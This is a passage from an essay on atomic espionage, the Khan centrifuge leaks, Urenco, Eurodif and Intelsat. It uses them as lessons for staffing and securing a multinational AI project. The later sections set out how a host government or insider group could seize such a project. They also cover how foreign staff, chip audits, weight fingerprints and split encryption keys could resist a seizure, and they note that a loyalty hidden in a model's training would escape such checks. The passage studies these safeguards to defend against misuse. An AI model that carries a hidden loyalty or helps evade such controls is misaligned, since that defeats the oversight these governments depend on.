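From August 1944 Fuchs worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who ran the division, called him one of its most valuable men. Fuchs passed information to Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a Soviet courier, in Boston in February 1945 and then in Santa Fe. Sketches of the plutonium bomb began to reach Moscow shortly before the Americans tested it in July, according to *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Higgins's newspaper interview with the Soviet physicist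 Yuli Khariton. In September Fuchs told Gold how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and described ideas for better bombs. The next month Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

Oppenheimer wrote that the British at Los Alamos had "complete access to all information and all reports", even in areas where they did no work. This seems to conflict with Fakley's statement that the Americans kept them out of plutonium chemistry and metallurgy. Perhaps the Americans barred them from the work but let them read about it. If so, the British seem to have made little use of the reports, since they knew little about plutonium metal after the war.

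Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory, where he went on spying. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, soon raised concerns about him. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

Fuchs was caught because Soviet intelligence had used its codes carelessly, which let American codebreakers read some of its wartime messages. AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency of the time, recorded that the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs in August 1949 from messages sent in 1944. MI5 could not reveal the codebreaking in court, so it needed a confession. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in East Germany, which gave the interrogator William Skardon a pretext for a series of talks. In December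 1949 Skardon accused Fuchs of spying. Fuchs denied it, but confessed in January 1950. On 1 March, after a trial of an hour and a half, the judge sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, the maximum.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

Khariton, who led the laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb, told Higgins that he and his colleagues already had their own design in 1945 and were reluctant to drop it for an American one. After the American explosions, the Soviets chose to copy a bomb they knew would work. The physicist Peter Kapitsa objected in a letter to Stalin that "the American way is very long and expensive". Khariton's team had sketches, including a cross-section of the bomb, but not all the calculations behind them. They redid the calculations in case the Americans had planted false information.

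The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949. Several people have estimated how much later the test would have come without the spies. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave his estimate in an interview reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The most recent estimate in the table comes from Gibbs's Cambridge thesis, *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*.

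| Who made the estimate | What they were counting | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Fuchs | up to 1 year |
| Groves | Fuchs | about 1 year |
| Dean | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Fuchs, Greenglass, Nunn May and Pontecorvo | at least 18 months |
| Gibbs | all the atom spies | at least 1 year |
| Khariton | the stolen American plans | 2 to 3 years |
| William Laurence, a New York Times reporter | Fuchs | at least 3 years, possibly 10 |

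The estimates do not all measure the same thing. The committee was thinking of the whole Soviet programme, including enrichment. Manson Benedict, a senior engineer on the Oak Ridge plant, told the committee that what Fuchs knew about diffusion alone would have saved the Soviets years of development. Even if he was right, the bomb they tested in 1949 used plutonium, so the diffusion secrets probably did little to bring that test forward.

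Estimates also depend on how good the Soviet programme would have been on its own. Laurence's estimate of ten years could be right only if it had been very weak, and Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, gives good reasons to doubt that. By 1937, Leningrad physicists had built and were using Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. After Hiroshima, Stalin put hundreds of institutes, design offices and factories to work on the bomb. Shamberg nevertheless calls the intelligence "very valuable".

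Some of the people who made the estimates had reason to prefer a low figure. Groves and Oppenheimer had run the project that Fuchs penetrated. Khariton was angry at former KGB officers who took credit for Soviet weapons, and in *The Khariton version* he and Smirnov reject the claim that spies deserve more credit than physicists for the first Soviet bomb. Yet Khariton's figure is higher than most of the American ones, which makes it harder to dismiss.

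Two other things Khariton said help narrow the range. He said that in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. Without the stolen plans, his team might have tested a similar bomb first, at about that date, so the plans would have saved about two years. The saving could have been longer, because working on the copy probably taught the team a good deal, or shorter, because it also took up their time. Khariton also suggested that the country had no bombs between the 1949 and 1951 tests because it was short of plutonium. If plutonium was as scarce before the 1949 test, a finished design would have had to wait for it, and the plans saved only the time the team would have needed to finish its own design after the plutonium was ready.

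The spying seems most likely to have brought the Soviet test forward by one to two years. The returning scientists may have saved Britain about as much time, although both figures are rough.

### Nunn May, Hall and Greenglass

Alan Nunn May, a British-born physicist and secret communist, joined the Montreal laboratory in January 1943 and visited the Chicago laboratory three times. Soviet officers in Ottawa knew his politics and his job before they approached him. He gave them a written report on atomic energy and samples of two kinds of uranium. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in 1945 with papers that exposed Nunn May, and a British court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 1946.

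David Greenglass was an American machinist who made moulds for the plutonium bomb's explosive lenses at Los Alamos. Soviet agents told his wife what he was working on, and she told him. He sold sketches and a written description of the bomb. He could not supply a mathematical formula about the lenses when a Soviet official asked for it, and Gold's superior later decided that a second trip to see him was not worthwhile. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him as the least damaging of its four cases, but said he might have passed on some practical know-how about the moulds that Fuchs did not have.

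Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York, was still a teenager when he went to Los Alamos in 1944. Later that year, he offered Soviet intelligence information about the plutonium bomb on his own initiative. The codebreakers eventually identified him too, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him and the public did not learn of his spying until the 1990s. The committee, writing in 1951, therefore believed that Greenglass was the only American with access to the secrets who had betrayed them.

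Fuchs was by far the most valuable spy the committee knew about. It estimated that some 200,000 people took part in the wartime work, but that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets "sweeping data of vital significance". A spy needed both access to the project and an understanding of it to supply such data. For foreign staff to be able to recognise a hidden attempt at seizure, a joint AI project would have to give them much the same understanding.

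### Did foreign nationality predict spying?

After Fuchs's arrest, the American senator John Bricker said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects. The committee's cases seemed to support him. Fuchs and Nunn May were British. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked at Montreal, had also become British by the time he disappeared into the Soviet bloc in 1950. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled, but it counted him because the Soviet Union now had access to whatever he remembered.

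More Americans were later found to have spied at Los Alamos. Hall was one, and in 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another, Oscar Seborer. With Greenglass, that makes three known American spies at the laboratory and one from the British Mission.

The mission was tiny, however. One of its nineteen scientists was a spy, or about 5 per cent, compared with three of around 3,000 American technical staff, or 0.1 per cent. A member of the mission was therefore about fifty times as likely to be a spy, but the British rate is extremely uncertain because it is based on one case. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 750 to one in four, and the lower end is close to the American figure. The comparison is also unfair to the British, because most of the 3,000 Americans had far less access than Fuchs and would have interested Soviet intelligence much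 less.

Communist sympathies were a better clue than nationality, since all the known spies had them, but so did many scientists who, as far as anyone knows, never spied. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over communist connections while Fuchs was still running its theoretical division.

Arnold's suspicion of foreigners led him to Fuchs, who was a spy. He thought it necessary to doubt foreign-born scientists because they had grown up among different moral and political standards. MI5 also intercepted the letters of Peierls, who was innocent, for several months in 1947 and investigated him again in 1949. Nunn May was born in Britain, so he would have escaped the same suspicion.

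None of these people spied for the country that sent them or the one they were born in. Fuchs did not spy for Germany, and he had no need to steal anything for Britain, which expected him to bring home what he knew. These cases therefore leave out one of the main worries for a joint AI project, a secondee who secretly reports to his own member state. The French scientists at Montreal who kept in touch with Joliot-Curie came closer to this. The known cases would understate this kind of spying anyway, because investigators found the Soviet agents largely through a Soviet defector and decoded Soviet messages. Neither would have revealed a British scientist passing forbidden material to London.

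### What Britain gained and lost

Although his job at Harwell was in atomic energy, Fuchs also helped Penney's weapons team with what he remembered and the papers he had brought home. He was arrested while the team was still developing the bomb. The team was able to test one without him 32 months later, perhaps because he had already told them most of what he knew.

The damage to Britain's relations with the United States is harder to measure. Despite the American secrecy law of 1946, the two countries and Canada had been discussing renewed atomic cooperation since the autumn of 1949. The talks stopped when the British arrested Fuchs. Brown treats his exposure as ending any prospect of a joint programme. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, put the outcome under the heading "Fuchs and failure". But British government historians argue in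 *What's the Context?* (2020) that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. They point out that the Americans were already reluctant to share nuclear know-how and the two governments had fallen out over Britain's recognition of communist China in January 1950.

The talks might therefore have failed even without Fuchs. His arrest certainly gave American opponents of sharing a strong new argument, and Fuchs came from the British side of the partnership. Attlee's government responded with positive vetting, under which officials investigate a person's background instead of only checking the files for anything against him. Kassimeris and Price say the government wanted to show the Americans it was serious about security.

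The two countries also quarrelled over access to Fuchs. The FBI wanted him to identify his American contacts and sent an agent to London within a day of the arrest, but the British would not let the agent see him. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, said that British law forbade it before the trial, and later added that a new interrogator might destroy the trust Skardon had built with Fuchs. According to the FBI's file, British officials also told the agent privately that the bureau had embarrassed them by identifying Fuchs first, and that they feared more bad publicity if it questioned him as well. The Americans interviewed him on 20 May, three and a half months after his arrest, and he recognised Gold from a photograph. Gold's evidence then helped lead the FBI to Greenglass, who had worked on the American side of the project.

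## What partners and staff took from enrichment and satellite ventures

Some later joint ventures divided ownership more evenly than the Manhattan Project had. British, Dutch and German shareholders have owned Urenco, which enriches uranium, since 1971. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, had members on several continents. Both promised their members access to the technology, but Urenco's best-known losses of technology were to countries outside the venture.

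### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas very fast. The heavier molecules tend to move towards the wall, so the gas near the centre contains slightly more uranium-235. Pipes carry this gas through a linked series of centrifuges, called a cascade, and each one enriches it a little more. Operators can use this process to make fuel for a power station or, if they enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb.

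Most of the enrichment work comes at the start, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. The table uses figures from *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), which an expert group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate. The last column follows from those figures by simple arithmetic.

| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Share of the work towards weapon grade already done | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 |
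|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None | about 140 kg |
| 3.5% | Power stations | about six-tenths | about 29 kg |
| 20% | Research reactors | about nine-tenths | 5 kg |
| 93% | Bombs and some naval reactors | All | about 1.1 kg |

A country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done more than half the work of making bomb material. The IAEA group thought that enough centrifuges to produce one bomb's worth would fit into a good-sized conference room, and that an established plant could produce that much in as little as a few months. Centrifuges also use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, the method Fuchs had worked on, so a centrifuge plant is easier to hide.

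### From a Soviet camp to Virginia

The physicist Jesse Beams separated uranium isotopes with a centrifuge at the University of Virginia in 1941, but the Manhattan Project preferred diffusion. The basic design of modern centrifuges came from the Soviet Union, where German-speaking scientists worked on it after the war. In an article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Jack Boureston describes how the design reached the West.

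Gernot Zippe was in a Soviet detention camp in the summer of 1946 when Manfred von Ardenne, a German scientist already working for the Soviets, got him out and took him to an institute in Sukhumi. There Zippe ran the experiments on rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. His team built a centrifuge whose rotor hung from magnets and was less than a foot long, with walls about 0.15 millimetres thick. By 1952 they had learned to join short rotors with flexible bellows to make longer, more powerful machines, and they ran six of these for more than 1,000 hours.

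In 1956, after leaving the Soviet Union, Zippe began working with the German company Degussa. At a conference the following year he realised how advanced his Soviet team's designs were, and he later patented the short centrifuge. From 1958 to 1960 he worked with Beams in Virginia. They exchanged information with Degussa, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the German atomic ministry, so by 1960 two Western governments could draw on what Zippe had learned in the Soviet Union.

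Zippe was better placed to reproduce his earlier work than the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos. He had run the experiments himself, and a small team could build and test a complete centrifuge. He could also keep improving his machines with the support of an industrial company.

Boureston also mentions analysts who think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. This can hardly be true of the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium, but it may be closer to the truth for later Soviet enrichment.

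### How Urenco's designs reached Pakistan and Iraq

By 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges. Each could have enriched uranium for its own power stations, but not at a competitive price. They signed the Treaty of Almelo that March to share the costs and sell enrichment to other countries. The arrangement gave every member equal access to improvements in centrifuge technology. An enrichment plant on German soil would have been controversial, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint plant in the Netherlands run by an international team.

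This sharing soon gave an outsider access to a German design. UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner, was "in a hurry" to set up a German centrifuge known as the G-2, according to a programme veteran cited in Nuclear Engineering International. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for UCN. He gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974, including extensive data on the G-2, and left for Pakistan in 1975.

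Pakistan decided in about 1972 to develop nuclear weapons but lacked the expertise. A Dutch government investigation later concluded that Pakistan had obtained and copied one of UCN's centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies found that it had also built two German models, the G-1 and G-2. Pakistan used these machines to produce enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, which it tested in 1998.

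Khan also passed the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but Iran and Libya made slower progress than Pakistan. Iran began its centrifuge programme in 1985 and received blueprints in about 1987, followed by around 2,000 components. Its suppliers probably also trained its staff to use some of the equipment. Yet until 1997 Iran concentrated on getting a centrifuge to work. Libya's early programme failed to produce a working machine even with help from a European expert. Libya later bought centrifuges and parts from Khan's network, and in January 2004 inspectors found much of the equipment still in its boxes.

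Pakistan had an advantage over Iran and Libya because it had Khan himself, who had learned from the engineers who developed the machines. This would fit what Collins found among the laser builders. But Pakistan also wanted the bomb urgently, Iran was at war until 1988, and Libya may not have tried very hard, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to Khan's experience.

At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked in partnership with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints and know-how for the G-1 centrifuge and nearly complete blueprints for a much more advanced carbon-fibre machine. International inspectors later found drawings in Iraq with the markings of Uranit, Urenco's German partner, and concluded that Iraqi spies had penetrated another German firm, Interatom. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq planned to have 500 centrifuges running by 1996.

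None of these recipients belonged to Urenco, and neither Khan nor the MAN experts were secondees from a member state. According to company experts and IAEA officials, a full-scale security investigation in the 1990s found no evidence that Urenco's own staff had passed technology to outsiders. The contractors had been the weak point, and Urenco afterwards tightened its internal controls and severely limited what consultants and contractors could see.

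Khan could have stolen Dutch designs from a purely Dutch company in much the same way. But the G-2 would probably not have been in the Netherlands for him to find, so the partnership increased how much one careless contractor could lose. The partners were also slow to learn from each other. The Dutch improved their security in the second half of the 1970s, but this did not prevent the German losses to Iraq. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) write in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that the three countries have had a common system for protecting information since at least the mid-1990s.

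### Partners' staff as a check on the host

Proposals to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership are older than Urenco, and interest in them revived after 1974, according to the Acronym Institute. They resurfaced after Pakistan confirmed at the end of 2003 that Khan had passed on its know-how. In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, asked experts from 26 countries to study how countries could share facilities for making and handling nuclear fuel.

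The group thought that a joint plant would be harder to misuse than a national one. Staff from several countries have different loyalties and interests, so they are less likely to let anyone divert material in secret, "provided that there is no collusion". They also make it harder for the host country to take over the plant. A host could expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, and run the plant alone. The foreign staff could not stop this by force, but expelling them would anger the other partners, perhaps provoke retaliation, and warn the rest of the world. The group thought other countries would need three months to respond, and hoped this would give them that time.

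The same staff could also spread the technology. The IAEA group warned that a partner other than the host might use what it had learned to build something on its own territory. This risk increases with the partners' access to the technology, which the group divided into four levels: full access, knowledge of how to assemble and maintain the machines, knowledge of how to operate them, and none at all. A host that did not already have the technology might also use the joint plant as cover for a secret one, passing off its research and purchases as legitimate.

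For new joint plants, the group listed multinational staffing as an advantage and wider access to know-how as a disadvantage. It did not try to calculate which mattered more, but suggested that the answer depends on what the partners already know. It thought the Urenco model suited partners who had each developed the technology themselves, since sharing it would teach them less. Where most partners had not, it preferred the model of Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company.

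France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran were the founding partners in Eurodif, and they jointly financed a diffusion plant in France in return for shares of its output. France ran the plant and alone had access to the sensitive technology, so the other partners could not learn much about how to enrich uranium. They also had very little control over the host. When Eurodif had to replace diffusion with centrifuges, the foreign shareholders had to rely on a confidential French assessment of the risks. Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant, although it got most of its initial investment back.

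Eurodif is good evidence that a joint venture can keep know-how from its partners, but it provides little evidence about whether such partners could stop a host that wanted to take over. The IAEA group thought Eurodif had restricted all the proliferation risks, including a takeover by the host. But France, the host, already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment technology, so it had little reason to divert material or break away.

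The physicist Frank von Hippel argued in 2011 that all enrichment plants should be under multinational control, and offered Urenco as a model. Critics thought this enthusiasm was misplaced. In *Rethinking Multinational Consortia*, Pollack (2011) asked whether there had been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation" than Urenco. He named Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as countries that had benefited from its technology.

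Pollack's other example is Eurochemic, a Belgian-based consortium that extracted plutonium and uranium from used fuel. From as early as 1970 it openly published schematic blueprints, process charts and operating results, so outsiders could get them without bribing staff or smuggling out papers. Pollack traces North Korea's reprocessing technology to Eurochemic.

Von Hippel and Pollack were mostly discussing different dangers. Von Hippel wanted to stop a host from secretly turning a plant to military use, and Urenco's losses to outsiders do not show that its international teams were bad at preventing this. Pollack's list shows how much a venture can lose while its owners trust each other. But most of these losses seem to go back to Khan and a few German specialists, so better control of contractors might have prevented many of them without changing who owned or staffed Urenco.

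Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), in *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management*, argued that the host of even a well-run joint plant could leave the NPT and quickly reconfigure the plant to make weapon-grade uranium. If it had the technology, the host could also run a small copy of the plant in secret. Foreign staff at the declared plant would probably see the reconfiguration, but they might never learn about the copy. Libya and Iran had both worked on centrifuges for about 20 years without the IAEA detecting it.

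Goldschmidt (not the French chemist of the same surname) therefore thought countries should give priority to guarantees of fuel supply. If they did build joint plants, he wanted at least three partners, none with a majority, and he wanted the technology kept secret from shareholders who did not already have it. A venture between two neighbours in which the host held most of the shares would add little protection.

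His two conditions are easier to combine in uranium enrichment than in AI, because checking an enrichment plant takes much less knowledge than building one. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium in the pipes and look for traces of highly enriched uranium around the plant. The IAEA group noted that inspectorates prefer to keep their own people away from centrifuge know-how, and foreign staff could presumably make the same checks without it. No check this simple would reveal a hidden loyalty that someone had trained into an AI model.

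No Urenco host has tried to expel its partners, so how well the arrangement would work has not been directly tested. The members were already allies, and Britain had its own bomb. But the partners have become more dependent on each other. In 1974 they gave up a plan to develop a single centrifuge together because each had invested heavily in its own. Through the late 1970s and 1980s each country could design, manufacture and run centrifuges by itself. After reorganising in 1993, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany.

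A member that left could keep running its existing plant, but it would have trouble making new centrifuges or improving them. Dividing the work between countries therefore made it harder to break away or to start a national programme. The protection was probably incomplete at first, because each country still had engineers who remembered how to do the other jobs.

### Sealed machines

Urenco later found a way for companies to run centrifuges without learning how to make them. Since 2006 its designs have belonged to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owned equally with the French company Areva. ETC supplies the centrifuges as "black boxes". The operator puts uranium gas in and takes enriched uranium out, but has no access to the technology inside. A joint AI project could similarly let staff use a model without giving them its weights.

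Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in practice, since regulators want to know that a plant is safe and the people who build its centrifuges have to know something about the parts. At the American plant, which opened in New Mexico in 2010, a small number of people at the US nuclear regulator and Urenco's subsidiary received some classified design information. Formal agreements between the governments covered how they could share it. A committee of the four governments behind ETC oversees the protection of its secrets, and shareholders have no seats on the committee.

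Black boxes would probably have made Khan's theft harder, since a contractor helping to set up a foreign machine would have seen much less of its design. But designers and manufacturers still need to understand the design, and the MAN experts' knowledge would have been just as useful to Iraq. Sealed machines also don't stop a host from misusing a plant it has seized. The machines would keep working for as long as the host could maintain them, and the host might need only a few months to make enough uranium for its first bomb.

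They also do not stop a member state from using the technology for its own military programme if the other members agree. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restart production of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which Britain has been getting from the United States. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the request seems to reflect doubts about that supply. The panel thinks Britain would most likely build a separate plant with ETC's centrifuges.

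The Treaty of Almelo does not rule out enriching uranium for British submarine fuel. It forbids the joint companies to make weapon-grade uranium for bombs but does not mention submarine fuel. It also forbids members without nuclear weapons to use the shared technology for military purposes, but Britain has nuclear weapons, so this ban does not apply to it. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco was set up, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by July.

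Britain's partners might still be able to block the plan. The treaties give them no explicit power to refuse Britain the centrifuges, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that Germany, the Netherlands or France could instruct its representatives in ETC's corporate structure to vote against supplying them. The panel expects the plan to go ahead anyway. France is unlikely to object, since its own plant already uses ETC centrifuges to enrich uranium for naval reactors.

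If the partners agree, technology from the joint venture will go to a member's military programme without any theft. But Britain would receive finished machines and might learn little that would help it make its own.

### What Intelsat's members were entitled to know

Intelsat was much more open. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all inventions, technical data and information in exchange for their money. Access to the technology was one of the main benefits for the Europeans, who had considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised that their own technology was too far behind.

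Intelsat's members had a right to information, but they did not necessarily learn from it how to build a satellite. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members were supposed to win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Less experienced companies presumably found that difficult, so the countries with the most to learn may have had fewer chances to practise. American arms-export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems.

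Several Intelsat members later had their own satellite systems. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972. France and Germany launched Symphonie, a regional one, in 1974, ten years after Intelsat's founding and sixteen years after the first American communications satellite. Eutelsat, a European organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983. These dates are consistent with members learning from Intelsat, but Forethought gives no example of an engineer or company using Intelsat's data to build a competing system.

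The timing has other explanations. European governments were already doing their own space research through a joint organisation. The Soviet Union was not a member of Intelsat but launched a communications satellite in 1965, so a capable country could manage without Intelsat's data. Intelsat's original agreements also disallowed regional systems, while the agreements that replaced them in 1973 included a procedure for approving such systems. This change may have mattered as much to Eutelsat as anything its engineers had learned.

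Access to rockets was probably a greater obstacle than access to information. In 1965 the US government banned launches from the United States of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and it renewed the ban in 1967. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979, and even Symphonie went up on an American rocket. The United States could therefore share a good deal about satellites and still control whether its partners could put rival ones into orbit.

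The information rules may have helped members build their own satellites somewhat sooner, but they do not seem to have done Intelsat much harm. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Some of its later competition had little to do with what foreign members had learned. American companies applied in 1983 to compete with it, and President Reagan allowed them to the following year. In the 1990s it lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables.

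## How mixed staffing could stop a seizure

The historical cases are poor evidence on whether foreign staff could stop a seizure in progress. No Urenco host has tried to expel its partners, and the British scientists at Los Alamos could do nothing when Congress cut them off. Another approach is to trace the steps a host government or an inside group would need to seize a joint AI project, and identify where foreign staff could obstruct them.

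### Why members would demand checks

In the Forethought note, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy alone. He expects members to insist on checks and balances because each country fears that the others will leave it powerless. He also thinks that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

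In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) use rough numbers to illustrate how requiring more conspirators lowers the risk of a seizure. They suppose a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. The risk is then 20 per cent if one leader controls the project, but 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴) if four leaders would have to conspire.

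Multiplying the risks works only if the leaders go wrong independently, and one reader of the article warned about correlated failures. If a war or some other crisis made all the leaders go wrong together one time in twenty, the risk could not fall below 5 per cent, however many countries joined. The model also assumes that the four governments would have to act together. If the host can send soldiers into the data centre, it needs nobody's agreement, and the risk returns to 20 per cent.

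Members may also demand checks and not get them. In MacAskill's design, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founding members have 15 per cent between them. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says this lets the United States "call the shots day to day", which is meant to make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

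Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what the AI may be trained to do, deploying a model and amending the treaty. The requirement for six founders may matter more than the vote count. Companies can buy into the 23 per cent of equity set aside for later investors, but they get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, just over two-thirds, but would still need the agreement of five other founders.

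Hiring and dismissal are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably choose or remove the project's staff by an ordinary vote. A treaty that relied on mixed staffing for protection would have to reserve certain posts for the partners' nationals and make it hard for the host to remove them.

### Getting people to take part

A seizure would probably begin with a few people at the top of the host government or the project. Foreign staff could learn of it at this stage only if some of them were senior enough to attend the discussions, or friendly with someone who did. More junior staff might first notice an odd request, such as a manager asking an engineer to give someone unusual permissions or to train a copy of the model without its usual restrictions.

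Seizing power has usually required a lot of help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing. From government, they cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him and the two most senior Justice Department officials left their posts rather than do it.

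The third official in line carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor, although the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency the following year. Similarly, a foreign engineer's refusal at a joint project would stop the seizure only if nobody else could do the job. Even if someone else could, her refusal might alert others.

The project can make particular people harder to replace. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without restrictions, and having more than one person review all the code that goes into a new model. A joint project could also require the approvers to come from different member states. Foreign approvers would need to understand the step in question and have real authority over it. A reviewer who cannot follow the code will probably approve whatever a trusted colleague has written.

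### Keeping the partners from noticing

The access foreign staff need to notice a seizure depends on what the host is doing. A guard or maintenance technician could report new locks, armed visitors or colleagues whose passes no longer work. An operator who sees the schedule and power consumption could report an unannounced training run.

Some of this monitoring does not need staff on site. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method would miss chips that the auditor did not know about, and foreign technicians could help find these by counting the chips on site.

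Checking a model's fingerprint also requires little knowledge. Davidson and colleagues propose computing this fingerprint, a short code, from the model weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several places. Anyone who recomputes the code later can tell whether the weights have changed. This would expose a host that tampered with a finished model, but if someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the model before the project took the fingerprint, the codes would still match.

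Finding a hidden loyalty of that sort takes far more access. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings and its training data, and ideally the training code and a detailed history of who changed it. All this access would make a foreign engineer the most useful check on a subtle seizure, but also the best recruit for a national programme.

Noticing a danger is of little use unless the warning reaches someone who can act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting system for a project run by the US government alone. It would give the technical teams, who will see new dangers first, a formal channel for dissent, a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous, and the power to start an emergency pause. One of its models is the CRITIC system for urgent American intelligence, which in its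 first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Most of these reports would go to the project's leaders and the US government, who might be the people carrying out the seizure. Hastings-Woodhouse includes internal power grabs among the emergencies that need a response plan, but in a joint project the foreign staff would also need a channel to their own governments that the host could not block. CRITIC, at least as it worked in 1979, would not have provided one, because although any official could write a message, only the National Security Agency could send it on.

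A private line home would also make leakage easy. Members could limit this by allowing only a fixed daily message that all is well and treating a missing message as an alarm. The message would carry no technical information, but its absence would not explain what had gone wrong.

The partners might have little time to respond. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works around the clock does thirty days of human thinking in a day. The IAEA group allowed three months for a response to the takeover of an enrichment plant. In that time, each copy of such an AI could do more than seven years of human work, and the host would be running a great many copies.

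### Keeping the systems running

After seizing the project, the host would still have to run it, but foreign staff could resign or their governments could order them home. Those governments' threat to ban their citizens from working on American projects would be stronger if the citizens already held important posts.

The American nuclear weapons programme carried on after the British left Los Alamos. The departure of foreign staff would hurt a host country most if they had skills that none of its own people had. An AI project could divide the work between countries, as Urenco did. One country's engineers could be in charge of the software that coordinates the chips, and another's could be in charge of preparing the data. This would slow the work, though, and host engineers who read the code every day would gradually learn how to do both jobs.

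Withdrawal might also come too late in MacAskill's example, where the United States seizes the data centres after the project has created AGI. Training the next model takes a large team of specialists, but running a finished one takes far fewer people. If the finished model can do essentially everything the departing engineers could, the host may soon be able to manage without them.

Foreign staff who hold passwords or keys could refuse to hand them over. This would take courage, because they would be living in the host country, probably with their families, and the host could arrest them. A government could better protect its citizens from that pressure by keeping the keys in its own country.

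### Split weights, distant data centres and shut-off switches

MacAskill's main technical safeguards keep the keys with the governments. The first is to encrypt the model weights, if this is technically feasible, and give each founding member a part. Nobody could then decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The footnotes in the forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, name a suitable method, Shamir's Secret Sharing.

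The scheme hides the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general determining a curve takes one more point than its degree. For a threshold of six, the project would choose a random curve of degree five that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each of the nine founders would receive a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders could pool their points, reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five would learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points and crosses the axis at that height.

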